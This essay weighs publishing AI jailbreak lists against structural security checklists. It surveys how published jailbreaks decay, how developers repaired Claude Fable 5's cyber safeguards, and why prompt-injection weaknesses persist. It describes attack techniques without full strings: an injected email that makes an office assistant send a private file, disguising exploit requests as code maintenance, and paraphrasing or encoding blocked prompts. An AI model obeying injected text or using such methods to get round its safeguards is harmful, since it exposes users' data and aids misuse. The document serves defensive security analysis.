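# Publishing AI attack lists or structural security checklists: how long each stays useful and whom each helps

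## What attack lists and structural checklists are

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. AI companies do it before they release a model, and outside researchers do it afterwards. Both could publish their findings as an attack list or a structural checklist. An attack list is a published collection of attack strings (the exact text of attacks, ready to paste) or ready-to-run attack code. A structural checklist is a published set of questions about a system's design, permissions and monitoring, and it contains no attack strings. The choice between them affects shelf life, which is how long the published item stays useful to an attacker or a defender.

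Organisations that test AI models by attacking them, known as red-teaming, have no settled custom for how much detail to publish. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises and found that the organisers had shared specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three. After one of these, on its early model Claude 1, Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models. In the other two, the organisers published examples and withheld the rest. In the remaining three, the testers judged the specifics too sensitive, because the model was already in public use or because the subject was national security. A US executive order defined red-teaming loosely, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", without specifying which flaws count, who should look for them or how to report them. Feffer and colleagues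 propose questions for people who plan such tests, including how they justify withholding or delaying any details.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model predicts the next piece of text, whatever the subject, so the companies that develop these models add refusal in layers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers used for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026 with safeguards meant to keep criminals from using its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The first layer is safety training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The next is safeguard classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. A classifier works from written rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote one set of these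 rules, which it calls a constitution, to exempt benign uses in detail.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and allow harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this over-blocking a safety margin. The margin causes needless refusals for honest users, but it also means that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier often ends up with something harmless.

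Two further layers, access controls and monitoring, concern people and accounts. Access controls limit who can use a model at all. For example, Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners. Monitoring happens after use, when the developer searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data for this purpose and lost some customer goodwill as a result.

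A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin, and others unlock only one harmful behaviour. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June 2026, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will and doubts that any model can be fully robust. Anthropic had a stake in this grading of jailbreaks when it published it, because the US government had just imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a bypass that the company considered minor.

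The seriousness of a jailbreak also depends on uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the jailbreak, or with a publication about it, beyond what they could already do. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same flaw rates zero for capability gain, since every scanner now detects it.

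In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model then follows them. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

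### One finding at four levels of detail

An office assistant built on a language model might read incoming email, open its user's private files and send messages. The company that makes such an assistant is the deployer. It builds its product on a developer's model and usually cannot change the model itself.

A tester places a canteen menu among a user's private files, then emails the user from an outside address. The email includes text meant for the user's AI assistant rather than the user. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant opens the menu and sends it to the tester. The menu is harmless, but the assistant could have leaked a contract in the same way.

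The tester can write up this one finding at four levels.

| Level | What the tester publishes | What a reader still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Attack string | The full text of the email, the name of the product, the date, and the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attack got the model to comply) | Nothing except access to a similar assistant |
| Technique | The general method: an incoming email can present instructions to the assistant as if they were part of its job | Wording of their own, and trials until some version works |
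| Structural weakness | The assistant takes in strangers' mail and its user's commands as one stream of text, and it can also open private files and send messages | A system built the same way, and a method of attack |
| Checklist question | "Can text from an outside sender lead the assistant to open a private file or send a message without a person's approval?" | A truthful answer about their own system |

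An attacker can word the same technique in a great many ways, which is why David C warns deployers against filters that look for known bad phrases.

The structural weakness in the table has two parts, and different companies are responsible for them. Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, so they process the user's command and a stranger's email alike, as text from which to predict more text. The deployer cannot fix that, but it did decide to let an assistant that reads strangers' email also open files and send messages. David C relays a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An outside sender has no right to open the user's files, so an assistant should not be able to open them while reading that sender's email.

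The checklist question applies the same point to any system the reader owns. It does not depend on which model the assistant uses or on whether anyone has attacked the assistant yet. The reader has to work out the answer. A full checklist would include many more such questions, for instance on logging.

Anthropic's severity scale helps show what attackers gain from each added level of published detail. It scores "discoverability", how easily an attacker can obtain a technique, separately from "ease of weaponization", how much effort it then takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A published technique gets the full score for discoverability, but the attacker still has to turn it into a working attack, and how hard that is depends on the technique and the attacker's skill. Publishing an exact attack string removes most of that effort too, at least while the string still works. Anthropic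 wrote the scale for jailbreaks, but the distinction also applies to the email assistant.

The assistant in this example is also realistic. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, studies a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker could extract data by sending a single email, without the user having to click on anything.

### CVE entries, CWE entries and exploit code

Software security has separate names for an individual flaw, a type of flaw and a way to exploit one. The Copilot case is an example of an individual flaw, because it has a public entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list.

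A CVE entry records one flaw in one product, or in several products that share the faulty code. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each entry to name at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw. Flaws that a supplier could fix independently should get separate numbers. Many entries appear through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. This period of silence is called an embargo. The Copilot entry, in the copy kept by GCVE (2025), has a one-sentence description, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and a link to Microsoft's advisory, but does not include the email.

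The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue in which each entry names a type of flaw. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* puts the number of types at over 900 and explains that many separate flaws share the same type as their root cause, regardless of vendor. The catalogue's entry for prompt injection is *CWE-1427*, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists 29 CVE entries that refer to it.

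The third thing is exploit code, a program (or here, a text) that takes advantage of the flaw. CVE entries can include a separate field for what is known about exploit code. The field is set to "none" for Copilot and "poc" (proof of concept) for one of the chat assistants on CIRCL's page.

In these terms, an attack string resembles exploit code, a structural weakness resembles a CWE entry, and a report that an attack worked on a named assistant on a given date resembles a CVE entry. An attack list is therefore closer to a folder of exploits than to the CVE database. Anthropic repeats the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of flaws helps defenders more than attackers. That view concerns reports that defenders can use to fix flaws, so it doesn't automatically extend to a collection of working prompts. Anthropic also points out that attackers can sometimes build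 an exploit from a public report or from the patch, so even a report without an exploit can do harm.

Some documents include both descriptions of weakness types and specific attacks. MITRE's entry for prompt injection describes a type of weakness but includes a few short sample attacks as illustrations. It also recommends looking for the weakness through both design review and live testing, and says that design review works best when combined with live testing.

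The parallel with software is loose in several places, most of all on repair. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by writing queries in a way that never lets the database treat the input as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a cure, because the model has no internal line between commands and input to enforce. MITRE is more optimistic, and its entry rates cleaning user-controlled input as highly effective. That rating seems to fit SQL injection, where dangerous characters can be listed, better than prompt injection, where any ordinary sentence might work as an attack. Cataloguing is also harder, because CVE numbering depends on telling apart flaws that a supplier can fix independently, and it is hard to say how many such flaws lie behind a thousand differently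 worded jailbreaks.

It can also be hard to record which version of an AI system an attack worked on. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page gives the exact affected and repaired versions for a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let users insert content into an AI agent's instructions. The Copilot entry has only a dash in place of a version number, since Microsoft runs the service on its own machines. Outsiders cannot check whether a string worked on last month's Copilot. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can still test old versions, but the developer cannot update the copies already in use.

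Models' outputs also vary from one run to the next. MITRE advises testers to run each case several times and to retest whenever the model changes. A string that works in three attempts out of ten is not closely comparable to a software flaw that an attacker can trigger at will.

The institutions differ as well. The CVE rules forbid refusing a flaw a CVE number solely because it involves AI, but they also advise against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a flaw. A safeguard classifier looks very much like such a technique, so many jailbreaks seem to fall outside the system. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and generally doesn't assign numbers to problems on its own servers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found prompt injection in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaking 27%. Minutes of the CVE Board,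 which oversees the programme, record the view that most AI issues arise in applications rather than in models, and a call for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

People disagree about whether to publish attack lists or structural checklists because the two have different strengths and weaknesses. Attack strings are concrete, and anyone with access to a system can test whether they work on it, but they may stop working and attackers can copy them. Checklist questions stay usable for longer and give attackers nothing to copy, but good answers are weaker evidence that the system would withstand an attack.

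## How a published jailbreak stops working

An attack string stops working only when the developer changes the model or the classifiers around it, so how long it works depends on how soon the developer learns of it and how much work goes into blocking it. Some developers block strings within weeks, while others leave well-known ones working for many months.

### From first sighting to replacement

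The developer has to see the string before responding to it. A researcher may report it, someone may post it on a forum, or staff may find it in stored conversations. Anthropic is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it plans to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This part of a repair can therefore take hours.

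The quickest fix is to block the exact text. A filter that matches known strings needs no training, so a developer could switch one on the same day, but an attacker can get past it by changing a few words. Before training a classifier, engineers therefore want variants of the string that are reworded, translated or attached to other harmful requests. They can sometimes start from only a few examples. They also need harmless requests that look similar, so that the classifier learns not to flag them.

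How long the retraining takes depends on what the developer retrains. The developer can replace a safeguard classifier without changing the main model. Anthropic describes several weeks of work to revise its biology classifier. After rewriting the rules, staff asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would still generally block harmful and dual-use research requests. This revision was meant to let more harmless questions through, but a repair that blocks a new attack needs most of the same steps.

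Retraining the main model takes more work and can damage its other abilities. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 20,000 safety examples. The model then refused more often under every jailbreak method they tried, but became less accurate on three ordinary language tasks, including judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

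Before releasing a new safeguard, the developer has to measure how many legitimate requests it blocks. Some jailbreaks present a harmful request as ordinary work, and these are hard to block without also blocking some ordinary work. The developer has to decide how many wrongly blocked requests to accept.

A developer that hosts the model can deploy the new classifier to every user at once, but replacing the model takes far longer. Until 16 February 2024, customers who asked OpenAI for "gpt-3.5-turbo" got a version from June 2023. Customers who asked for "gpt-4" were still getting a June 2023 version in August 2024, as Chu, Liu and colleagues noted in *JailbreakRadar* (2025).

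As a rough guide, noticing a string and blocking its exact text takes hours, retraining a classifier takes weeks, and replacing a model takes months. The times for retraining and replacement come from cases with known dates. The time for blocking is an estimate based on the work involved, because developers seldom publish timings for individual steps.

### A simple model of decay

Suppose someone publishes a list of strings that all work on one model on the day of publication. The simplest model assumes that the same proportion of the remaining strings stops working each week. The share still working after time t is then

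S(t) = exp(−kt)

where k is the rate of loss. The half-life, the time after which half the strings have stopped working, is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k. If the half-life is three weeks, k is about 0.231 per week. After 13 weeks, a quarter of a year, S = exp(−0.231 × 13), which is about 0.05. About 5% of the list still works.

Real lists decay in steps rather than smoothly. Few strings stop working between updates, but one update can disable many at once because strings on the same list often share a technique or even whole sentences. If the developer makes a single update in week 13 and it disables 95% of the list, 5% of the strings still work at the end of the quarter, just as the smooth curve predicts. But an attacker who picks up the list in week 12 finds every string working, whereas the curve predicts about 6%.

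A formula that fits this pattern better multiplies the effects of successive updates:

S = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here each r is the number of strings that work just after an update divided by the number that worked just before. In the example, r is 0.05. The ratio is 1 if an update changes nothing relevant, and it can exceed 1 if an update weakens a safeguard and old strings start to work again. A half-life fitted to data like these mostly reflects the developer's release schedule.

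The model also treats each string as either working or not, which ignores variation between runs. Suppose an update cuts a string's attack success rate from 90% to 30%. An attacker who can make five independent attempts still has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Whether the string counts as expired depends on how many attempts the attacker can make before monitoring detects the attack.

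### Do strings expire within weeks?

Testing the claim that strings expire within weeks requires repeating the same attacks on the same service over a long period. Chu and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. They used the 12 of their study's 17 published attacks that need no access to a model's internals, and tested them on 160 questions in 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies forbid.

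On GPT-3.5, 11 of the 12 attacks became less successful on 16 February, the day OpenAI moved customers to the newer version. The change largely stopped the human-written prompts and most of those that obfuscate a request, but the success rates of three automated methods that generate new prompts stayed fairly steady. After this jump, which the second formula describes, success rates fluctuated only a little.

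GPT-4 stayed on one version throughout, and only two of the 12 attacks became less effective against it, both slightly. If attacks had a three-week half-life, about 0.1% of a list would still work after 30 weeks. Twelve prominent attacks are too few to estimate a general half-life from, but they show that jailbreaks did not reliably stop working "within weeks" on one of the most widely used models of 2024.

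The same study suggests that a string's age matters less than the developer's effort. One human-written prompt in the January 2024 tests came from a website where users voted for their favourite jailbreaks. It succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, but never with Meta's Llama 3, released eight months earlier. Without the jailbreak, Llama 3 answered 39% of the forbidden questions, mostly in milder categories such as political campaigning, so adding it made the model refuse more. Chu and colleagues think the most heavily safety-trained models have learned to reject the jailbreak wording itself.

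Liu and colleagues looked at a longer run of versions, comparing successive GPT, Llama and Qwen models. They used three automated jailbreak methods. One makes random changes to human-written templates. In the other two, an attacker model keeps rewriting the prompt according to how the target replies, and one of these explores several lines of attack at once. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful, and the team ran every test three times. The preprint, *Robustness Over Time* (2023), which the team extended after first posting it, gives the share of attacks that each GPT version refused:

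| Model and version | Changed templates | Attacker model, single line | Attacker model, several lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 14% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 56% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 21% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 34% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 54% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 14% | 63% | 72% |
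| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 46% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 55% | 23% | 35% |

GPT-4o improved with each release. GPT-3.5 improved sharply in November 2023 but lost most of the gain in the next version. GPT-4 improved for two releases, and then its refusal rate against changed templates fell from 54% to 14%. In these reversals, r would rise above 1.

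The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best of the three GPT-3.5 versions but did worst at ordinary classification. On one sentiment test, its accuracy was 19%, compared with 87% for the previous version. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems caused the drop, but they could not inspect OpenAI's models to check.

The open-weight families were no more consistent. From the largest Llama 2 chat model to the largest Llama 3 chat model, the refusal rate rose slightly against two of the methods and fell from 57% to 47% against the third. The newest 32-billion-parameter Qwen model refused plainly worded harmful questions more often than its predecessors but was less robust to attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that updates do not consistently improve robustness.

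That conclusion applies to techniques more than to stored strings. All three methods generate new prompts for each target, so a string saved from 2023 could have failed on versions where the method that produced it still succeeded. The team also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 weekly in early 2024, but only with texts altered to make a model mislabel them, not with jailbreaks. GPT-3.5's results changed at the same February update, while GPT-4's barely changed. This agrees with the results of Chu and colleagues, although the two teams share several members.

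In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from four online platforms. The most effective had success rates of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had "persisted online for over 240 days". This figure, sometimes cited in this debate, is how long the text had stayed in circulation, not how long OpenAI took to fix the prompt. The high success rate suggests that the prompt still worked when the researchers tested it.

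A few weeks is a more plausible estimate of how long a published jailbreak keeps working if the count starts when a developer decides to block that technique and has a separate classifier to retrain. The evidence doesn't support starting the count on the day of publication.

### The repair of Claude Fable 5

Under heavy pressure, Anthropic blocked one technique for jailbreaking Fable 5, and the dates are well documented. It released the model on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to presenting the task as ordinary code maintenance. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

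On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when it replied publicly that day. The company argued that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, known flaws. It also argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly all releases of the most advanced models would stop.

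Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker little or no extra capability. However, the results come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, and its posts do not explain the government's technical reasoning. The dispute also prompted the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

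Despite the disagreement, over about two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to target the behaviour the report described. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, judged both versions extraordinarily strong.

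The new classifier also hinders honest users because it more often flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Fable 5 had been strict from the start. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model before its withdrawal because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

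The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report. It doesn't show how the classifier would do against someone who studied it and designed a new variant. The 19 days are also hard to generalise from, because they included negotiations with the government as well as engineering, and nobody could misuse Fable 5 while it was offline. A jailbreak posted on a forum would normally stay usable while the developer works on a fix, and it would rarely get this much attention.

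### Ten minutes and seven hours

Once a developer has blocked the known strings, an attacker has to find a new one. The time this takes is another measure of how well repairs work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew. The second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

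The comparison suggests that a public attack list could save an attacker hours of work on one model and very little on another released six months later. But Davies did not say whether his team had tried the same public attack on the second model, so the talk does not directly show that the attack had stopped working. He also called time a rough metric. His team are specialists who have attacked models for two years, and a beginner without a working attack string might take much longer or give up.

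Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment in classifiers and safety training, and sees little sign that models become robust just by becoming more capable. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a capability benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The difference between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with this.

Developers also put more effort into protecting some subjects than others. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The same string could therefore fail on one subject and work on another. Someone who tests an old string only on the best-protected subject will overestimate how completely it has stopped working.

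Even the stronger safeguards only slowed the team down. It had jailbroken every model it tested, and its methods had become more sophisticated as the defences improved.

### Where old strings keep working

A published jailbreak stops working only when someone changes the system. For an unmodified copy of an open-weight model, S(t) stays at 1 as long as somebody runs it, even if a safer successor is released. Chu and colleagues also tested Vicuna, an open-weight model from March 2023. The public prompt that never succeeded on Llama 3 succeeded on 99% of questions with Vicuna.

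This matters mainly for products that companies build on open-weight models, because those companies can put a filter in front of the model. Attackers who run their own copy have no reason to install a filter, and they may not need a jailbreak string, because they can remove the refusals by altering the parameters. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models against attackers with that access.

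A product can also stay on an old version of a hosted model. Deployers often choose a fixed version so that their product behaves consistently, but the product then keeps that version's safety training. Some customers stay on an old version without choosing it. In the first half of 2024, those who requested "gpt-4" without naming a version got the one from June 2023. That version refused 50% of the single-line attacks in the table above, while the January 2024 version refused 68%. None of these studies counted how many products run on outdated versions.

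A small rewording can make a blocked jailbreak work again, even on a fully updated system. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI had acted against jailbreak prompts in circulation, but that paraphrased versions could get past its safeguard. They also identified 28 user accounts that had curated jailbreak prompts for over 100 days, averaging nine prompts each.

Chu and colleagues measured how much difference new wording makes. They put a small input filter, also from Meta, in front of nine models. The filter cut the average success rate of the study's strongest attack, which builds on a fixed template, from 87% to zero. It did far less against the two methods in which an attacker model writes fresh prompts, whose success rates fell only from 64% to 56% and from 65% to 59%. With all eight of the study's defences running together, those two methods still succeeded on 16% and 19% of questions,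 while the fixed-template attack stayed at zero.

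## Why the weaknesses behind the prompts last longer

Attack methods that write a new prompt for each target can keep working after a developer has blocked every known string, because blocking certain wording doesn't fix the weakness that made it effective. Four properties of models and the products built on them explain much of this. Models process instructions and data as one stream of text. Training a model to refuse conflicts with training it to help, and covers fewer kinds of input. Many requests are harmless from one person and harmful from another. Products often give their models access to files and tools, which a successful attacker can then use.

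### Instructions and data in one stream

A parameterised query, the standard fix for SQL injection, works because the database settles what the command is before it fills in the user's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this to the grammar of SQL, which lets a parser tell code from data. English has no such grammar. The same sentence, such as "Please forward the attached file", is an instruction when the user types it and data when it appears in an email the user wants summarised.

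Developers try to compensate by tagging each part of a chat model's input as coming from the deployer, the user or an outside source such as a web page, and by training the model to give some sources more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of the tags. They wrapped the same passages of web text in different tags, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

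They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In passages where the model had been reasoning to itself, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning. The average was 83% after the team removed all the tags, and 85% after they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. The style of the text determined how the model represented it, and the tags made almost no difference.

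This affects whether attacks work. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where it measured the most. That is only a correlation, but when the team rewrote one kind of injected text to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

A model could resist an injected command by detecting that the text came from a web page and ignoring any command in it, however worded, or by matching the command to attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly rely on matching. Adding another attack string to the training data improves the matching but doesn't help the model track where text came from.

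Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of such training can be enough. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of some text and has to guess whether the source was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

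P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.98, the best possible observer is still wrong 1% of the time.

Some overlap is certain at the model's input, because the word "the" gets the same representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where each word's representation also reflects its context, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it. The practical importance of their argument depends on that assumption. They also leave open how long an attacker would need to find an input that exploits the overlap.

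*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related result about wrappers, which alter prompts before they reach the model. Some unsafe prompts must get through any wrapper that responds smoothly to small changes in a prompt and leaves safe prompts unchanged. The proof doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt outright, as Fable 5's classifiers do. These results are good reasons to doubt promises of complete prevention, but they are little help in predicting how well a particular product will hold up.

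### Helpfulness against refusal

Prompt injection depends on confusion about who is speaking. In most jailbreaks, the speaker is clearly the user, who openly asks for something the model should refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why models sometimes comply, and later researchers have built on both.

They call one explanation competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two aims. The conflict is present in the training itself. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an earlier model whose method GPT-4 builds on, it rewarded answers that people preferred, but it also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour or getting worse at predicting ordinary text. In simplified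 form, the training maximised

preference score − β × drift + γ × skill at predicting ordinary text

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. Refusals earn their reward through the preference score. The other two terms protect what the model learned before safety training, including its habit of continuing whatever text it is given. Blocking a string changes none of these terms.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a vast range of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. The model can therefore interpret many inputs, such as unusual formats and encodings, that its safety training never covered. Greater ability can make this worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to decode harmful requests written in one common encoding, so it gave no useful answer, while GPT-4 decoded them and complied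 with about a third.

Wei and colleagues also describe an apparent patch that stopped one type of attack but left the model vulnerable to others. Anthropic appeared to have trained Claude v1.3, a model from April 2023, to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including some that worked on GPT-4, and the model also refused a harmless request presented as role-play. But for each of the 32 harmful requests in their main test set, at least one of their other attacks succeeded.

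Later studies have mostly supported the idea of gaps in coverage. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to refuse three types of unfinished harmful prompt, and it became more vulnerable to most of the types they had left out. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa combined known techniques against gpt-oss-20b, and the attack success rate rose from 14.3% for a single technique to 71.4%. They tested only seven subjects, so the rise was from one success to five, which is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

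A developer can also reopen a gap while working on something else. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) compared open-weight models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning on harmless material such as maths and code. The models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests before this training and 60% to 95% after it. A developer who had marked a jailbreak as fixed before the training would have needed to test it again.

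*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) makes the original account more specific, arguing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reviews further evidence for this. If a reply starts by complying, the training does little to make the model switch to refusing. On this account, the weakness looks easier to fix than if it came from a general conflict of aims, because developers can train models to refuse partway through a reply.

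Researchers still can't fully explain why particular jailbreaks work, according to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), an attempt to refine Wei and colleagues' account. But different attackers seem to find the same weaknesses. Two people, one of them in September 2025, independently arrived at the same general framing for a jailbreak. This suggests that deleting either person's prompt from the internet would not have kept the approach hidden for long.

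### The same request from different people

Better safety training would not settle every case, because the text of a request sometimes doesn't give enough information to judge it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It prohibits some uses, such as building ransomware, and considers others benign, such as analysing logs. The two categories in between cover "dual use" work, which can serve attackers or defenders. The low-risk category includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and the high-risk category includes writing exploits and breaking into systems as part of a security test.

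Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day. According to Anthropic, its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and whether they have authorisation. A user's claim to have authorisation doesn't prove it, because a criminal can make the same claim.

Suppose 999 professionals and one criminal send the same request for a test exploit, word for word. A classifier that sees only the text must either help everyone, including the criminal, or refuse everyone, including the professionals. More training data cannot improve the choice, because the text contains nothing that distinguishes the senders. In the formula above, TV is zero, so nobody could do better than chance at telling a professional's request from a criminal's.

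A developer that blocks one wording of such a request therefore leaves the underlying problem unfixed. An attacker can reword the request or pick another task that professionals also do. The developer can widen the block, but that also hurts honest users, as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 did.

Anthropic aims to block the high-risk category for everyone until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It makes a similar tradeoff in biology, where it considers misuse potentially catastrophic. When a biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so honest biologists and people with bad intentions both get a weaker answer.

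Checking who users are would address the cause more directly, since it supplies information that the text lacks. Anthropic already does a version of this by offering Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Some of the risk then shifts to approved users, who could misuse the model or have their accounts stolen.

### Access that an attack inherits

The harm a successful attack does depends largely on what the model can access. David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program with special privileges into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in a conventional program, but he thinks language models are "inherently confusable". He advises deployers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

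Ye and colleagues cite research in which attackers used an email invitation to make an AI assistant locate their target, extract data and turn on a boiler. The invitation's wording got past the model's safeguards, but the assistant could do these things only because someone had connected it to the services involved. If the developer blocks that invitation, the next attacker can still use those connections.

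For the same reason, a low attack success rate can be misleading. An email assistant that resists 99% of injected instructions will still almost certainly follow at least one if an attacker makes 500 independent attempts. If a person must approve everything the assistant sends, even a successful injection cannot send a file out without that approval.

Real attempts are not fully independent, and a deployer might notice the attack long before the five-hundredth email. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed attempts to use a tool can be an early warning. That helps only if the deployer keeps records of those attempts and someone acts on them.

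Unlike the other weaknesses, excessive access is one the deployer can usually fix without waiting for the developer. It persists mainly because access makes the product useful. An assistant that can't open files or send messages is safer, but many customers would have little reason to buy it.

### Lasting weaknesses can become expensive to exploit

The strongest evidence that weaknesses outlast particular defences comes from attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and set out to test whether each defence would fail, rather than how much effort that would take. Their result therefore shows that the weaknesses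 remained, but not that they were easy to exploit.

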